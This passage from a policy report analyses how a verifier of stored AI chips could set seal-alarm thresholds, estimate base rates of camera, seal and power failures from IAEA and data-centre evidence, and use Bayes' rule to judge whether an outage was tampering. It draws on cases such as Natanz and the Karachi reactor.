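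α = 1 − Φ((T − 10)/4) and β = Φ((T − 30)/6),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations from its average. As before, α is the chance of a false alarm and β the chance of missing a real opening.

| Threshold T | False alarms a year | Chance of missing an opening |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 134 | 1.0% |
| 20 | 12 | 4.8% |
| 24 | about one every two years | 15.9% |

A second reading can reduce both false alarms and missed openings. Suppose inspectors set the threshold at 16, clean every seal that raises an alarm, and read it again. If the errors in the two readings are independent, about 9 false alarms a year remain, and the chance of missing an opening is about 2%. Both figures are lower than for a single reading at a threshold of 20, but the second reading adds 134 readings.

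The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that the two readings are independent. Cleaning removes dirt, but a fibre that has clouded with age gives the same high score the second time. For those seals, inspectors need another kind of evidence, and at a chip site the obvious choice is to open the rack and count the chips.

Opening a sealed cask of spent nuclear fuel is a major operation, so a nuclear verifier has a strong reason to avoid false alarms. A verifier of stored chips can tolerate many more of them, because recounting 64 chips might take only an hour or two. In the example, even recounting after each of the 134 first alarms would mean fewer than three recounts a week, which resident inspectors could manage. A low threshold therefore suits chip sites, as long as the inspectors do the recounts.

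### Accidental breaks at Natanz

At Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, IAEA seals and cameras cover the centrifuges, the uranium and the stations where uranium gas enters and leaves. In July 2010 the agency wrote to Iran about several incidents in which the plant's operator had broken seals. Iran replied on 9 August that the breaks were accidental and that it had told the operator to be more vigilant. In its report of 6 September, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2010), the agency neither accepted nor rejected this explanation. It said it would evaluate the consequences after the next physical inventory verification, a check of all the nuclear material in the plant, planned for October.

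A senior diplomat told AFP about four seal breaks. Two had ready explanations that inspectors could verify, and the other two still needed evaluation. The diplomat also said that a seal can break by accident when somebody moves equipment, and that the plant contained "many, many seals".

Inspectors checked the inventory between 16 and 27 October 2010. The IAEA was still assessing the results in November. By February 2011 it had confirmed how much uranium gas had gone through the plant but had not finished the material balance. Neither the November nor the February report gives a finding on the four seals in its section on the plant, so the outcome for the two doubtful ones is unclear.

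In a letter of 4 April 2011, Iran told the IAEA that the operator had accidentally broken a metal seal in the area where gas enters and leaves the plant. In its May report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011), the IAEA again deferred the question to the next inventory check. Inspectors began that check on 15 October, and the IAEA was still evaluating the results on 8 November. On 24 February 2012, the IAEA (2012) reported that the inventory matched Iran's declaration, within the usual measurement uncertainties, and concluded that the broken seal therefore had "no consequences for safeguards".

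The agency never announced whether it believed the operator. It established that the uranium was there, which made the cause of the break matter much less. This is a sensible way to settle a broken seal because no one has to prove what a worker intended. It also protects an honest host, which cannot easily prove that a break was accidental.

However, inspectors did not begin the inventory until more than six months after Iran's letter, and the finding took almost eleven months. Stolen chips could finish a banned training run long before that, so a chip verifier could not wait for an annual check. Inspectors can instead count the chips behind one broken seal on the day they find the break.

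An agreement should require an immediate recount after every broken seal, whatever the host's explanation. The verifier should still record the cause of each break, because a series of breaks might be strong evidence of tampering even though a single break is weak evidence. Natanz had at least five broken seals by April 2011. Whether that is many depends on how many seals the plant had and how often seals break elsewhere.

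### When the seal is intact

Vulnerability tests, such as those by Roger Johnston's group at Los Alamos National Laboratory, found that many seals can be defeated, so an intact seal doesn't prove that the door stayed shut. More expensive seals can also be vulnerable. Gov1's *New nuclear seal of approval emerging* describes a seal from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, based on quantum optics, that addresses a known weakness in certain optical seals. The IAEA has an independent body assess all its sealing systems for vulnerabilities, which should remove known weaknesses.

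The IAEA can check the container as well as the seal by scanning its surface with a laser and comparing the result with an earlier three-dimensional map, which would reveal whether somebody had cut the wall and welded it shut. This works well for a steel cask, but an ordinary server rack is a much worse container because it has thin panels, ventilation holes and cable openings. Stored chips do not need cooling or cables, so the host could keep them in closed metal crates, and inspectors could photograph every surface.

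The verifier can test the seals by opening some racks whose seals look intact. In the hypothetical site with 500 racks, suppose somebody has emptied eight of them, removing 512 chips, and left every seal apparently intact. By the IAEA's sampling formula, inspectors would have to open 157 racks at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the eight, or about three a week over a year. That would be too slow to stop a diversion, since 512 H100s would finish a banned run in about 23 days. But if inspectors found even one empty rack behind a seal that looked intact, the verifier could no longer trust that type of seal on any other rack.

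## How often safeguards equipment fails by accident

The four broken seals at Natanz in 2010 are hard to judge without knowing how often seals break at plants where nobody is cheating. A verifier needs a base rate like this for each kind of equipment it uses, but there is little public evidence. The IAEA publishes a percentage that is hard to interpret, a few old studies cover particular cameras, and the best information on power cuts comes from outside nuclear inspection.

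### The IAEA's availability figures

The IAEA reported in *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020) that its digital cameras, unattended monitors, electronic seals and instruments for measuring nuclear material had exceeded a target of 99% availability. Availability for the same kinds of equipment exceeded 99.9% between July 2024 and June 2025, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

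The IAEA defines "availability" in a footnote as one minus the ratio of system failures to total system uses. This definition ignores how long a failure lasts, so a camera that stops for an hour presumably counts the same as one that stays dark for three months. Engineers normally use the word for the share of time that a machine is working. On that definition, 99% would allow each camera to be dark for 3.7 days a year, and 99.9% would allow about nine hours.

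The percentage also isn't a yearly failure rate, because the footnote doesn't define a "use", which could be a day of recording or the whole period between two inspections. At the end of 2019 the IAEA had 1,425 cameras operating or ready to use, at 261 facilities. The table shows the largest number of camera failures a year that each percentage would allow, assuming cameras perform as well as the other equipment.

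| If one "use" means | Failures a year at 99% | Failures a year at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| a year of operation | 14 | 1 |
| three months of operation | 57 | 6 |
| a month of operation | 171 | 17 |
| a day of operation | about 5,200 | about 520 |

For a chip site with 40 cameras, a record of 99.9% could mean at most one failure in 25 years or at most 15 failures a year. If three cameras failed in one year, the host would look careless or worse under the first reading but better than average under the second.

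In 2019, IAEA staff spent 1,133 days in the field installing, maintaining and supporting equipment, not counting travel and rest. That is less than a day per camera, and it includes new installations and work on every other kind of device. The number of days does not give a failure rate, because staff can fix some faults remotely, or several in one visit. But 5,200 camera failures a year would be hard to fit into 1,133 days unless most of the cameras recovered without a visit.

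The IAEA also counts failures of systems, which are built to keep working when a part fails. The agency attributes the systems' high availability to redundancy, modularity and preventive maintenance. If one of two cameras on a rack door fails and the other keeps recording, the system may not have failed. The availability figure therefore probably understates how often single cameras fail, which a verifier needs to know when trying to explain why one camera stopped recording.

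The IAEA says only that its equipment exceeded each figure, so the rise from 99% to 99.9% does not show a tenfold improvement. The true value in 2019 could already have been above 99.9%. Some improvement is plausible, because the agency has been replacing its older cameras. It had installed 1,031 newer cameras by the end of 2019, up from 881 a year earlier, and had almost finished the replacement by mid-2025.

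The figures don't cover metal cap seals, which have no electronics. The IAEA verified about 25,900 seals of all kinds in 2019 but does not report alongside that total how many of them were broken. If accidents had broken one seal in a thousand, inspectors would have found about 26 broken seals worldwide that year, and four at Natanz would be a large share for one plant. If accidents had broken one in fifty, the total would be over 500, and four would be unremarkable. At the hypothetical chip site with 500 sealed racks, where inspectors check each seal four times a year, the same two rates would produce 2 or 40 accidental breaks a year, and nobody outside the agency can tell which rate is closer to the true one.

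### One failure in 170 camera-months

A field test is easier to interpret because it gives both the number of failures and the time the cameras ran. Between 1996 and 1998 the IAEA tested its first digital cameras in working conditions. Pepper and colleagues report one failure in 170 unit-months, where a unit-month is one camera running for one month. That failure was the case of corrupted data that engineers attributed to bad grounding.

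170 unit-months are about 14.2 camera-years, so the test suggests a rate of one failure in 14 years, or about 0.07 failures per camera per year. A chip site with 40 such cameras would expect

40 × 1 ÷ 14.2 ≈ 2.8 failures a year.

If failures occur independently at a steady rate, that average implies that about one year in 17 would have no failures and about one in 15 would have six or more. A verifier that saw no failures one year and six the next would not have good evidence that anything had changed.

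The larger problem is that the rate rests on a single failure. Had the camera's data survived, the estimate would have been zero. The standard 95% interval for a count of one runs from 0.025 to 5.57 expected events, or about 0.1 to 16 failures a year at a site with 40 cameras. The test rules out weekly camera failures at such a site, but a verifier cannot use it to determine whether to expect one failure a decade or one a month.

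The estimate of 2.8 failures a year for 40 cameras fits the newer availability figure of 99.9% only if a use lasts about five days or less. If a use lasts three months, today's cameras fail far less often than the test suggested. Either is possible, since the test covered models from the 1990s.

Field tests also miss causes of failure that are absent from the test sites, such as the neutrons that disturbed these cameras after the IAEA had approved them. By 2001 the agency had installed over 200 digital units. At the field-test rate, 200 units would have about 14 failures a year, but Pepper and colleagues don't report how many units failed after installation, so readers can't check this estimate. They warn that equipment will always fail at some rate and that the IAEA needs a contingency plan for these failures.

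A longer test would give a better estimate, but it would have to be large. To show with 95% confidence that 40 cameras will average fewer than one failure a year between them, a verifier would need about 120 camera-years with no failures, which means running 120 cameras for a year or the site's own 40 for three years. A consultancy that advised on the IAEA's camera trials concluded that demonstrations of this kind are either very costly or difficult to carry out.

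Once an agreement is running, collecting failure data adds little cost. Twenty chip sites with 40 cameras each would produce 800 camera-years of experience in the first year, more than 50 times as much as the field test. At the field test's failure rate, the verifier would see about 56 failures and would know the true rate to within about 30%. However, some of those failures could be tampering, so the measured rate could include cheating as well as accidents. To reduce this problem, the verifier could run identical cameras in buildings it controls, such as its own warehouses. Failures there would show how often the equipment breaks down without a host nearby, but not how often a host's trolleys hit it.

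### Film cameras and the constant failure rate

The arithmetic above assumes a constant failure rate, meaning that a camera that has worked for two years is as likely to fail tomorrow as one installed last week. If the rate is λ failures a year, the chance that a camera survives t years is e^(−λt). IAEA staff made the same assumption for the film cameras of the 1980s. Hooper and Kerr (1984) estimated the reliability of individual cameras and of systems with several cameras in *An Analysis of IAEA Surveillance Camera Reliability*.

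One study measured a camera's life both by the time and by the number of frames it took before failing, and concluded that frames were more useful. This makes sense for a film camera, which has to move film and work a shutter for every picture. A camera that takes a picture every five minutes does twice as much mechanical work in a month as one that takes a picture every ten. If the verifier counts only months, the busier camera will look unreliable, and so will the host whose site needs more frequent pictures.

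Digital cameras have no film to jam, so calendar time is probably a better measure than frames for parts such as batteries. Frames could still matter for the memory card, which wears slightly with each picture it stores. A chip verifier should record both, which takes almost no extra work because the cameras already log the number of recordings.

A constant failure rate is a reasonable first assumption for the middle of a camera's life, but less so at either end, because new equipment often has manufacturing faults and old equipment wears out. This matters more for a chip agreement than for the IAEA, whose cameras differ in age. A new verifier would probably buy most of its cameras at once, so it would see a cluster of early failures in the first year and a cluster of worn-out batteries some years later. Both clusters could look like a campaign of sabotage, but neither would be evidence against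 the hosts.

Hooper and Kerr also examined how the repair time of a single camera affects the reliability of a whole system. Suppose two cameras watch each rack door, each fails 0.07 times a year, and the failures are independent. The door loses both views only if the second camera fails while the first is waiting for repair. If repairs take three months, this happens to each pair about 2 × 0.07 × 0.07 × 0.25 ≈ 0.0025 times a year, or once in about 400 years. A site with 20 such pairs would lose both views of a door about once in 20 years. If repairs take a week, this would happen at the site less than once in 250 years.

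Faster repair is therefore one of the cheapest ways to avoid a monitoring gap, but it depends on learning of the fault quickly. In 2019 the IAEA collected data remotely from 775 surveillance sources, about half as many as it had cameras. The IAEA reports carrying out over 3,000 verification activities in the field in 2024 at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, an average of between two and three per location. A camera without a remote link could easily be out of service for months before an inspector arrived. Resident inspectors at a chip site should find such a fault much sooner.

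### The Karachi reactor

In 1981 American officials used a failure rate as evidence of cheating. Pakistan's KANUPP reactor, near Karachi, was built to a Canadian design that lets operators change the fuel while the reactor runs, and fuel that has spent only a short time in such a reactor is a good source of plutonium for weapons. While Canada supplied the fuel, IAEA inspectors could compare Canada's shipments with the number of fuel rods at the plant. In September 1980 Pakistan announced that it could make its own fuel, and the IAEA then had to rely on Pakistan's figures.

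The Christian Science Monitor's *On the trail of the A-Bomb makers; Antinuclear battle nears climax* reports that the IAEA had mounted adapted 8 mm Minolta film cameras in pairs, one wide-angle and one telephoto, in sealed boxes with glass fronts. The cameras pointed at the spent fuel pond and a decontamination bay and took a picture every eight to ten minutes, which is 144 to 180 frames a day, or at least 13,000 in three months. Inspectors checked the seals, developed the film in a darkroom at the plant and reloaded the cameras.

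The Christian Science Monitor's *US thinks Pakistan using A-power fuel for weapons* (1981) summarises a New York Times report in which congressional arms control and intelligence officials said they suspected Pakistan of diverting fuel because surveillance equipment had a high failure rate and the spent fuel was hard to account for. On 17 September 1981 the IAEA's director general, Sigvard Eklund, privately told the agency's board that he could no longer ensure that inspections were completely reliable in some countries. He named none, but people at the meeting said he mainly meant Pakistan.

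There was also an innocent explanation, the heat and humidity of the plant's coastal site. Pakistan agreed to let the cameras be treated with silica gel, a drying agent, to stop them breaking down. An earlier breakdown may also have been accidental. In the US State Department's declassified cable *IAEA Safeguards in Pakistan* (1978), an American diplomat in Vienna reported a conversation with David Fischer, a senior IAEA official. A former inspector for Pakistan had told Fischer that some monitoring equipment at KANUPP, a television camera as Fischer remembered it, had broken down. The inspector did not think the Pakistanis had caused the breakdown or even knew of it.

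This is second-hand testimony about a different failure three years earlier, so it does not rule out that Pakistan caused the 1981 failures. The head of Pakistan's nuclear programme denied any diversion, but Pakistan refused some of the IAEA's requests to move cameras and would not let developed film leave the country. Both refusals affected what the IAEA could see, and they are probably better grounds for suspicion than the breakdowns.

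The "high rate" of failures cannot be assessed from the newspaper's summary, which gives neither the number of failures nor how often the same camera model failed elsewhere. It also leaves unclear whether the officials were comparing KANUPP with reactors in cool, dry buildings or with others on tropical coasts. Humidity could easily make a camera in Karachi fail several times as often as one in Canada. A fair test would compare KANUPP's cameras with identical ones that took pictures equally often in a similar climate, and would check whether failures became rarer after the silica gel arrived.

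The same mistake could happen with chips. A verifier that applied one worldwide failure rate would suspect honest hosts at sites with harsh conditions and be too lenient with hosts at sites with mild ones. A dry, air-conditioned chip store with clean power should have fewer equipment failures than the average nuclear plant, so a verifier should be more suspicious of failures there.

### Power and network outages at data centres

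Chip sites will resemble data centres more than reactors. The best-known statistics on data centre outages come from the Uptime Institute, a company that certifies and advises data centres and surveys their operators every year. In the mid-2020s, about half of the operators it surveyed reported an outage in the previous three years. Power problems were the most common cause of serious outages, and network and computer faults caused many of the rest.

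If outages arrive at a steady rate, a 50% chance of at least one in three years corresponds to about 0.23 a year, or one about every four years. This estimate is rough because operators define outages differently and some will have had more than one outage. Some also run several data centres, which would make the rate for a single site lower.

Uptime sells services meant to prevent outages, so it benefits when outages seem common and expensive. The operators it surveys answer voluntarily and have reasons to leave out embarrassing incidents. These biases push in opposite directions, but there is no reason to think they cancel out. Cloud providers' promises of 99.9% or 99.99% availability are no better as evidence, because they are contract terms that set when customers are compensated.

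Surveys of data centres can also miss power failures that interrupt monitoring, because operators report an outage when customers lose service. If the grid fails for ten minutes and batteries and generators keep the servers running, the operator may have nothing to report. But the lights in a storage room might still go out, leaving the verifier with ten minutes of black pictures. A store of switched-off chips might have no generators at all.

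Grid statistics are more relevant to such a store, and they vary greatly between countries. In recent years the average American electricity customer has lost power for at least five hours a year, and for much longer in years with severe hurricanes. The official German average is about a quarter of an hour, but it excludes interruptions of three minutes or less and those the regulator attributes to exceptional events such as natural disasters. A large site with its own high-voltage connections should lose power for less time than the average household in either country.

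A verifier can directly measure how often the power fails at each proposed site before an agreement takes effect. A simple recorder on the power supply would log every interruption, including short ones, for six months or a year. The host has an incentive to make its power look unreliable during that period, because extra power cuts would make later ones seem more normal. The verifier should therefore compare the record with older data that the grid operator collected before anyone had proposed the site.

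The rate of network outages is harder to estimate because an operator's figures cover the connections its customers use, while the verifier's data may travel over a separate line. The verifier would get a more useful figure by sending a small test message over its own line every few minutes and logging the ones that fail to arrive.

### Failures with no known cause

No public source appears to break down failures of safeguards equipment by cause, country and site. The IAEA probably holds much of this information. In 2019 it developed software to manage equipment incidents and problems, with a knowledge base of solutions. It has reasons to keep the details private, since a list of failures by site would show a host where monitoring is weakest, and states would resent being compared. The agency marked its 2019 implementation report for restricted distribution, though a copy is online.

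A chip verifier could publish more without much risk. Yearly totals by type of equipment, cause and climate would not reveal which camera has a weak battery, particularly if the verifier repaired the faults before releasing the figures. Each host could also receive its own complete record. The verifier would also have to publish how many devices were running and for how long, because readers could not calculate failure rates from the totals alone.

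The hardest choice is how to treat unexplained failures. Engineers often cannot find a cause, and searching for one is expensive. The US programme that supports IAEA safeguards contributed over $500,000 to finding and correcting the problems with the first digital cameras, on top of what it paid for independent testing. No verifier will spend that much on every camera that restarts unexpectedly.

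Suppose a verifier records 100 camera failures in a year. It traces 70 to accidents, finds no proven tampering, and cannot explain the other 30. If it counts the 30 as accidents, it will publish a rate of 100 accidents a year, and any undetected tampering among them will make later tampering look more normal. If it counts them as suspicious, honest hosts will build up a record of suspected misconduct that they cannot disprove. There were between 70 and 100 accidents and between 0 and 30 acts of tampering, and the verifier can preserve that information only by recording the 30 in a separate category, "cause unknown".

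The category also keeps the verifier from recording wrong guesses as causes. If the IAEA had logged the failures of its first digital cameras as "oscillator fault", the designer's original suspicion, many of the entries would have been wrong. The single failure in the field test may be another example. The engineers only suspected bad grounding, and the camera corrupted its data, as cameras later did when neutrons hit them.

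Each entry should therefore give the cause and the evidence for it. "Battery dead, log shows a steady decline over six weeks" has enough evidence to be recorded as a battery failure, but "probably a power surge" should stay under unknown until somebody confirms the surge. If engineers later reproduce a fault in a laboratory, the verifier can move the old cases to the right category and correct the base rate for every site that uses the same equipment model.

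## Estimating the chance that an outage was deliberate

To judge whether an outage was innocent, the verifier needs the accidental failure rate and estimates of how likely the outage would have been if the host were cheating and how likely cheating was before anything failed. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, combines the three. Nobody has records of hosts stealing chips from monitored sites, so the examples use assumed figures for cheating to show the arithmetic.

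### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule is simplest with odds instead of probabilities. If the probability of cheating is p, the odds are p ÷ (1 − p), so a probability of 20% is the same as odds of 0.25, or one to four. Evidence changes the odds by a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio, P(E | cheating) ÷ P(E | honest), is the probability of the evidence E if the host tampered, divided by its probability if the outage was an accident. A ratio above 1 raises suspicion and a ratio below 1 lowers it.

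Take a chip site with 40 cameras. At the failure rate from the IAEA's field test in the 1990s, it would have about 2.8 accidental outages a year, or 0.233 a month. If these arrive independently, the chance of at least one in a given month at an honest site is 1 − e^(−0.233), or about 21%. Assume that one site in 1,000 cheats in a given month and that cheating always causes an outage. The likelihood ratio is then 1 ÷ 0.21 ≈ 4.8, and an outage changes the odds to

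(1 ÷ 999) × 4.8 ≈ 0.0048,

which is a probability of about 0.5%. The outage has made cheating almost five times as likely, but cheating is still very unlikely. Among 1,000 such sites, about 209 would have an outage that month, and 208 of them would be honest.

Assuming that cheating always causes an outage overstates what the verifier can learn from a month without one. A thief who can open a seal without leaving a mark may cause no outage. If this is true of one theft in ten, a month without outages lowers the probability of cheating from 0.1% to 0.01%, not to zero as the assumption implies.

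Repeated outages are stronger evidence than a single one. *Probability and Measurement Uncertainty in Physics*, a primer on Bayesian methods, illustrates this with a player whose friend keeps winning and may be cheating. After each win, the player updates the previous estimate of the chance that the friend is a cheat. Suppose a host either cheats every month, causing an outage each time, or never cheats. If the verifier starts with a one-in-1,000 chance of cheating and updates it the same way, the chance rises to 0.5% after one month with an outage, 2.3% after two in a row, 10% after three, 35% after four and 72% after five.

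The player in the primer can be certain only if he catches his friend cheating or the friend confesses. If he stops playing, he may offend an innocent person. A verifier that accused a host after the fifth month would be wrong 28% of the time. Unlike the player, though, the verifier can count the AI chips at the site.

The estimate for five months also assumes that each month's outage was a separate accident. If all five came from one bad batch of batteries, they are closer to one accident than to five, so multiplying by 4.8 for each month greatly exaggerates the evidence.

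### A camera and its seal fail together

The same problem arises when two devices fail on the same day. If the site has 500 racks under electronic seals, each of the 40 cameras watches 12 or 13 seals. If accidents disable two seals a year across the site, by breaking them or stopping their reports, one of the seals in front of any given camera would fail about once in 20 years. If that camera goes dark for three days, the chance that one of its seals fails in the same three days is about 1 in 2,400. With 0.233 camera outages a month, an honest site would have both failures together about once in 10,000 months, or more than 800 years.

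If cheating always causes both failures, the likelihood ratio is 10,000. With a prior probability of one in 1,000, the odds of cheating become 10,000 ÷ 999, or about ten to one, which is a probability of about 91%.

Now suppose the verifier saved money by running the cameras and the seals' data connection from the same mains supply, without batteries. If the power fails once in 100 months, an honest site will lose a camera and its seals together about that often. The likelihood ratio falls to 100, and the probability of cheating is about 9%. The two cases differ only in the wiring. The verifier would receive the same fault reports in both, and the host's behaviour could be the same.

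A power cut that disables both the camera and the seal is a common-cause failure. Reactor engineers have studied such failures for decades because backup pumps and generators are useless if one event stops them all. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the components most prone to common-cause failure are usually similar in purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. A camera and a seal differ in purpose and manufacturer, but they share a room, and often a technician and a network cable.

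Engineers often summarise the risk as β, the share of a device's failures that also disable its partner. At the site described earlier, a pair of cameras watches each of 20 doors, and each camera fails 0.07 times a year. If failures were independent and repaired within a week, the site would lose both views of a door less than once in 250 years. If β is 10%, it would lose both about 20 × 0.1 × 0.07 = 0.14 times a year, or once in seven years. Faster repairs would barely reduce this rate, because the two cameras fail at the same moment.

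After a joint failure, the verifier should therefore first find out whether the failures had a common cause. If the power stayed on throughout, a power cut cannot explain them, and the estimate rises back towards 91%. The verifier can check neighbouring devices on the same supply, since a real cut should have stopped them too. If the whole district lost power, the joint failure is hardly evidence of cheating. A tripped breaker inside the site is harder to interpret because the host can trip it on purpose.

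Buying batteries and separate cables before an agreement starts would prevent some monitoring gaps and make the rest easier to interpret. In the example, separate power supplies make a joint failure 100 times rarer at honest sites, so a joint failure would be 100 times stronger evidence of tampering.

### Seven outages in a year

A verifier may also notice that one site has had an unusual number of outages, none of them suspicious in itself. If accidents occur independently at a steady rate, the number in a year follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k outages is

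P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!,

where λ is the expected number and k! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to k. Adding up the probabilities for 0 to 6 outages and subtracting the total from 1 gives the chance of seven or more. For λ = 2.8 it is about 2.5%. The table shows the result for several thresholds.

| Outages in a year | Chance at an honest site | Honest sites flagged a year, out of 100 |
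|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 15% | 15 |
| 6 or more | 7% | 7 |
| 7 or more | 2.5% | 2 or 3 |
| 8 or more | 0.8% | about 1 |

A verifier that flagged every site with seven or more outages in a year would flag two or three out of 100 honest sites each year. Similarly, three outages in one calendar month would happen about once in 47 years at any given honest site, but about twice a year among 100 honest sites.

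Medicine has the same problem when an unusual number of patients die while one nurse is on duty. Green, Gill and colleagues (2022) wrote guidance on such cases for the Royal Statistical Society, *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence*. Unlike in most murder trials, it is uncertain whether there was any crime at all, and the same is true of a camera outage. Green and colleagues compare the clusters of deaths to lotteries. A Californian couple once won two lotteries in one day, at odds that one estimate put at one in 26 trillion, and nobody seriously claimed that this proved fraud. So many people play that somebody will have extraordinary luck. Similarly, a verifier with 100 sites should ask how likely it is that at least one of them would have such a bad year by chance.

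The 2.5% is a p-value, the chance of at least this many outages if only ordinary accidents are happening. It is also a mistake to read it as the probability that the host is honest. To get the probability of cheating, the verifier needs a likelihood ratio and a prior probability of cheating. Suppose a cheating host would cause four extra outages a year on average, making 6.8 in total. Exactly seven outages are then about nine times more probable at a cheating site than at an honest one. If one site in 100 cheats in a given year, seven outages raise the probability of cheating to about 8%. That justifies a closer look at the site, but 11 out of 12 hosts with seven outages would be innocent.

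Even a very small p-value does not settle whether an outage was deliberate. In 1988 prosecutors charged Jane Bolding, an intensive care nurse in Maryland, with killing patients by injecting them with potassium chloride. She had been the primary nurse during 57 cardiac arrests, while no other nurse had more than five in comparable periods. An epidemiologist testified that the probability of this happening by chance was about one in 100 trillion. A judge acquitted her, finding that the statistics at most placed her at the scene.

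The epidemiologist's figure, if correct, ruled out pure luck, but murder was not the only other explanation. Green and colleagues stress that a hidden factor, such as a change in the kind of patients on a ward, can raise the death rate whenever one person is on duty. Similarly, seven outages at a chip site can be good evidence that the site's true failure rate is above 2.8 a year without being good evidence of tampering. The cause could be building work, or damp, which may have made the cameras fail at the Karachi reactor.

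The count can also be biased. Once analysts suspect a host, they may record a two-minute interruption there as an outage and ignore the same interruption elsewhere. The usual remedy, which Green and colleagues recommend for hospital investigations, is to hide the suspicious facts from the people who classify the evidence. Technicians at the verifier's headquarters could classify faults from the logs without knowing which country the cameras were in. The verifier should also fix the threshold and the counting period in advance, because almost any site will have an alarming cluster of outages if somebody searches enough different periods.

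### The details that move the estimate

The details of an outage usually change the estimate more than the fact that one happened. The most important are when and where it happened, whether vehicles were moving at the time, which devices it affected and how quickly the host reported it. The table gives an invented likelihood ratio for each.

| Detail of the outage | Chance if accidental | Chance if a theft | Likelihood ratio |
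|---|---|---|---|
| It happens at night | 1 in 3 | always | 3 |
| It affects the one camera on the loading bay | 1 in 40 | always | 40 |
| A truck is on site | 1 in 10 | always | 10 |
| Two cameras fail, and both watch the same door | 1 in 39 | always | 39 |
| The host reports it late | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 | 5 |

The ratio of 10 for the truck applies only to large thefts, because one person can carry several chips out on foot. The fourth row concerns selectivity. If two of 40 cameras fail on the same night for unrelated reasons, the chance that the second covers the same door as the first is 1 in 39. A failure that removes both views of one door and nothing else is therefore suspicious, unless the two cameras share a cable.

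A late report is weaker evidence of tampering than it looks in the table, because a dishonest host can easily report on time. Prompt reporting should therefore lower suspicion only slightly. A late report can still count against a host's account, as Iraq's late notice about its damaged camera did in 1997.

Multiplying the ratios is reliable only if the clues are independent of each other, both among accidental outages and among deliberate ones. If they were, an outage at night, at the loading bay, with a truck on site would have a combined ratio of 3 × 40 × 10 = 1,200, which would raise the probability of cheating from the 0.5% that applies after any outage to about 85%.

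Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the details are independent among accidental outages, and they probably aren't. Suppose the site takes its deliveries at night, and one accidental outage in 20 happens when a reversing truck knocks the camera's cable loose. The hour, the place and the truck then occur together in at least 5% of accidental outages, so the combined ratio is at most 20 and the probability of cheating is at most about 9%. The details are then weak evidence rather than near-proof, because a single delivery can account for all three.

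Reporting speed also depends on the time of day. If nobody is at the control desk at night, an honest host may report half of its night-time outages late. A late report of a night-time outage then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is not evidence either way.

One solution is to treat linked details as one question, such as how often the loading-bay camera fails during a night delivery when nobody is cheating. Another is to draw the links between details in a diagram. Beaumont, Day and colleagues, in *An in-depth case study*, do this for an arms control inspection using a Bayesian belief network, in which arrows run from causes to effects and each event has a table of probabilities that depend on its direct causes. In their example, one country checks whether another's closed box contains a nuclear weapon, using an instrument that shows only a green or a red light. An arrow runs from whether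 the host is cheating to its choice of method, which can be tampering with the instrument, presenting a substitute radioactive source, or both.

Their model also includes the inspectors' defence against tampering. The host builds a pool of instruments, and the inspectors choose some to use and others to take away and examine, so the host cannot know which group a tampered instrument will end up in. A chip verifier could build a similar network with "truck at the loading bay" as one event and arrows from it to the hour, the place and the loose cable, so that the calculation would count the delivery only once.

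### Confidence in an ageing count

The examples so far concern months in which something failed, but a verifier also has less reason to trust a count as it ages, even when nothing has visibly gone wrong. *Attaining and Maintaining a Continuity of Knowledge to Draw Safeguards Conclusions* (Bean, Blair and Pickett, 2014) treats continuity of knowledge as a level of confidence that rises and falls. The three did the research while working at the Idaho, Sandia and Oak Ridge national laboratories, and published it in the bulletin of ESARDA, a European association for safeguards research.

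In their account, confidence is highest just after inspectors have measured the material. It declines as time passes, recovers when somebody checks a seal or reviews the pictures, and drops suddenly when a device fails. Below some minimum, inspectors have to verify the material again. For a single method, such as a seal, they write confidence as a function of the quality of the first measurement, the time since then, how often inspectors check, the known failure rate and what an adversary might do. If these factors are independent, they can be multiplied:

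C = C(initial knowledge) × C(time) × C(checking rate) × C(failure rate) × C(adversary) × …

Each term lies between 0 and 100%. A seal that scored 99%, 95%, 98%, 97% and 90% would have an overall confidence of about 80%, and any term of zero would make the product zero.

One formula for combining several monitoring methods takes a weighted average of their confidence scores. By contrast, the IAEA's all-or-nothing rule for material under two devices accepts a result only if both devices worked, their data match the operator's declarations and there is no sign of tampering. Under the formula, if a camera fails and scores zero while the seal beside it still scores 90%, equal weights give a confidence of 45%, and the verifier can decide whether that is enough to avoid a recount.

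The average can never be higher than its best component, which is a serious flaw. If a seal scores 90% and the verifier adds a camera that scores 70%, the average drops to 80%, although an extra camera cannot make a theft easier to hide. If the scores were chances of noticing a theft and the two devices failed independently, both would miss it only 10% × 30% = 3% of the time. Bean, Blair and Pickett acknowledge that the formula is a significant simplification that leaves out common modes of failure.

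They also leave for later analysis how much confidence remains if a seal appears broken but the camera in the same area shows no undeclared activity. Bayes' rule can answer this for given inputs. Suppose the verifier thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that somebody opened a particular rack. With the alarm threshold of 20 from the earlier example of seal readings, an opened seal is about 150 times as likely as an untouched one to raise the alarm, so an alarm raises the probability to about 13%. If the camera would miss an opening only one time in 50, footage showing no opening lowers the probability to about 0.3%. This calculation fails if the same trick defeats both devices, and a capable host would look for one.

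Their rule for how often to check is more directly useful for chips. It comes from sound recording, where engineers must measure a signal at least twice per cycle of its highest frequency to reproduce it. If a host would need twelve months to divert a significant amount of reactor fuel, inspectors should check at least every six months. By the same reasoning, a verifier worried about 1,000 stolen H100s, which could finish a banned training run in under 12 days, should check about every six days. Different parts of a system need checking at different rates. An inspector might look at an electronic seal once a month, while the seal tests itself for tampering every millisecond.

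Bean and Tyree (2018), in *Quantitative Analysis for Attaining and Maintaining Continuity of Knowledge*, propose a statistical model for long-term nuclear storage sites such as the planned American repository at Yucca Mountain. They cite the models insurers use to predict catastrophes and base theirs partly on data such as past accounting violations. A chip verifier would have no such data at the start of an agreement.

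### Disputes over the inputs

Choosing the prior, the probability of cheating before any evidence, is a political judgement. One site in 1,000 is a convenient figure, but no experiment can confirm it. Governments will disagree about the prior and will suspect their rivals more than their allies. The table uses the likelihood ratios from the earlier examples to show how much the choice matters.

| Evidence | Prior of 1 in 10,000 | Prior of 1 in 1,000 | Prior of 1 in 100 |
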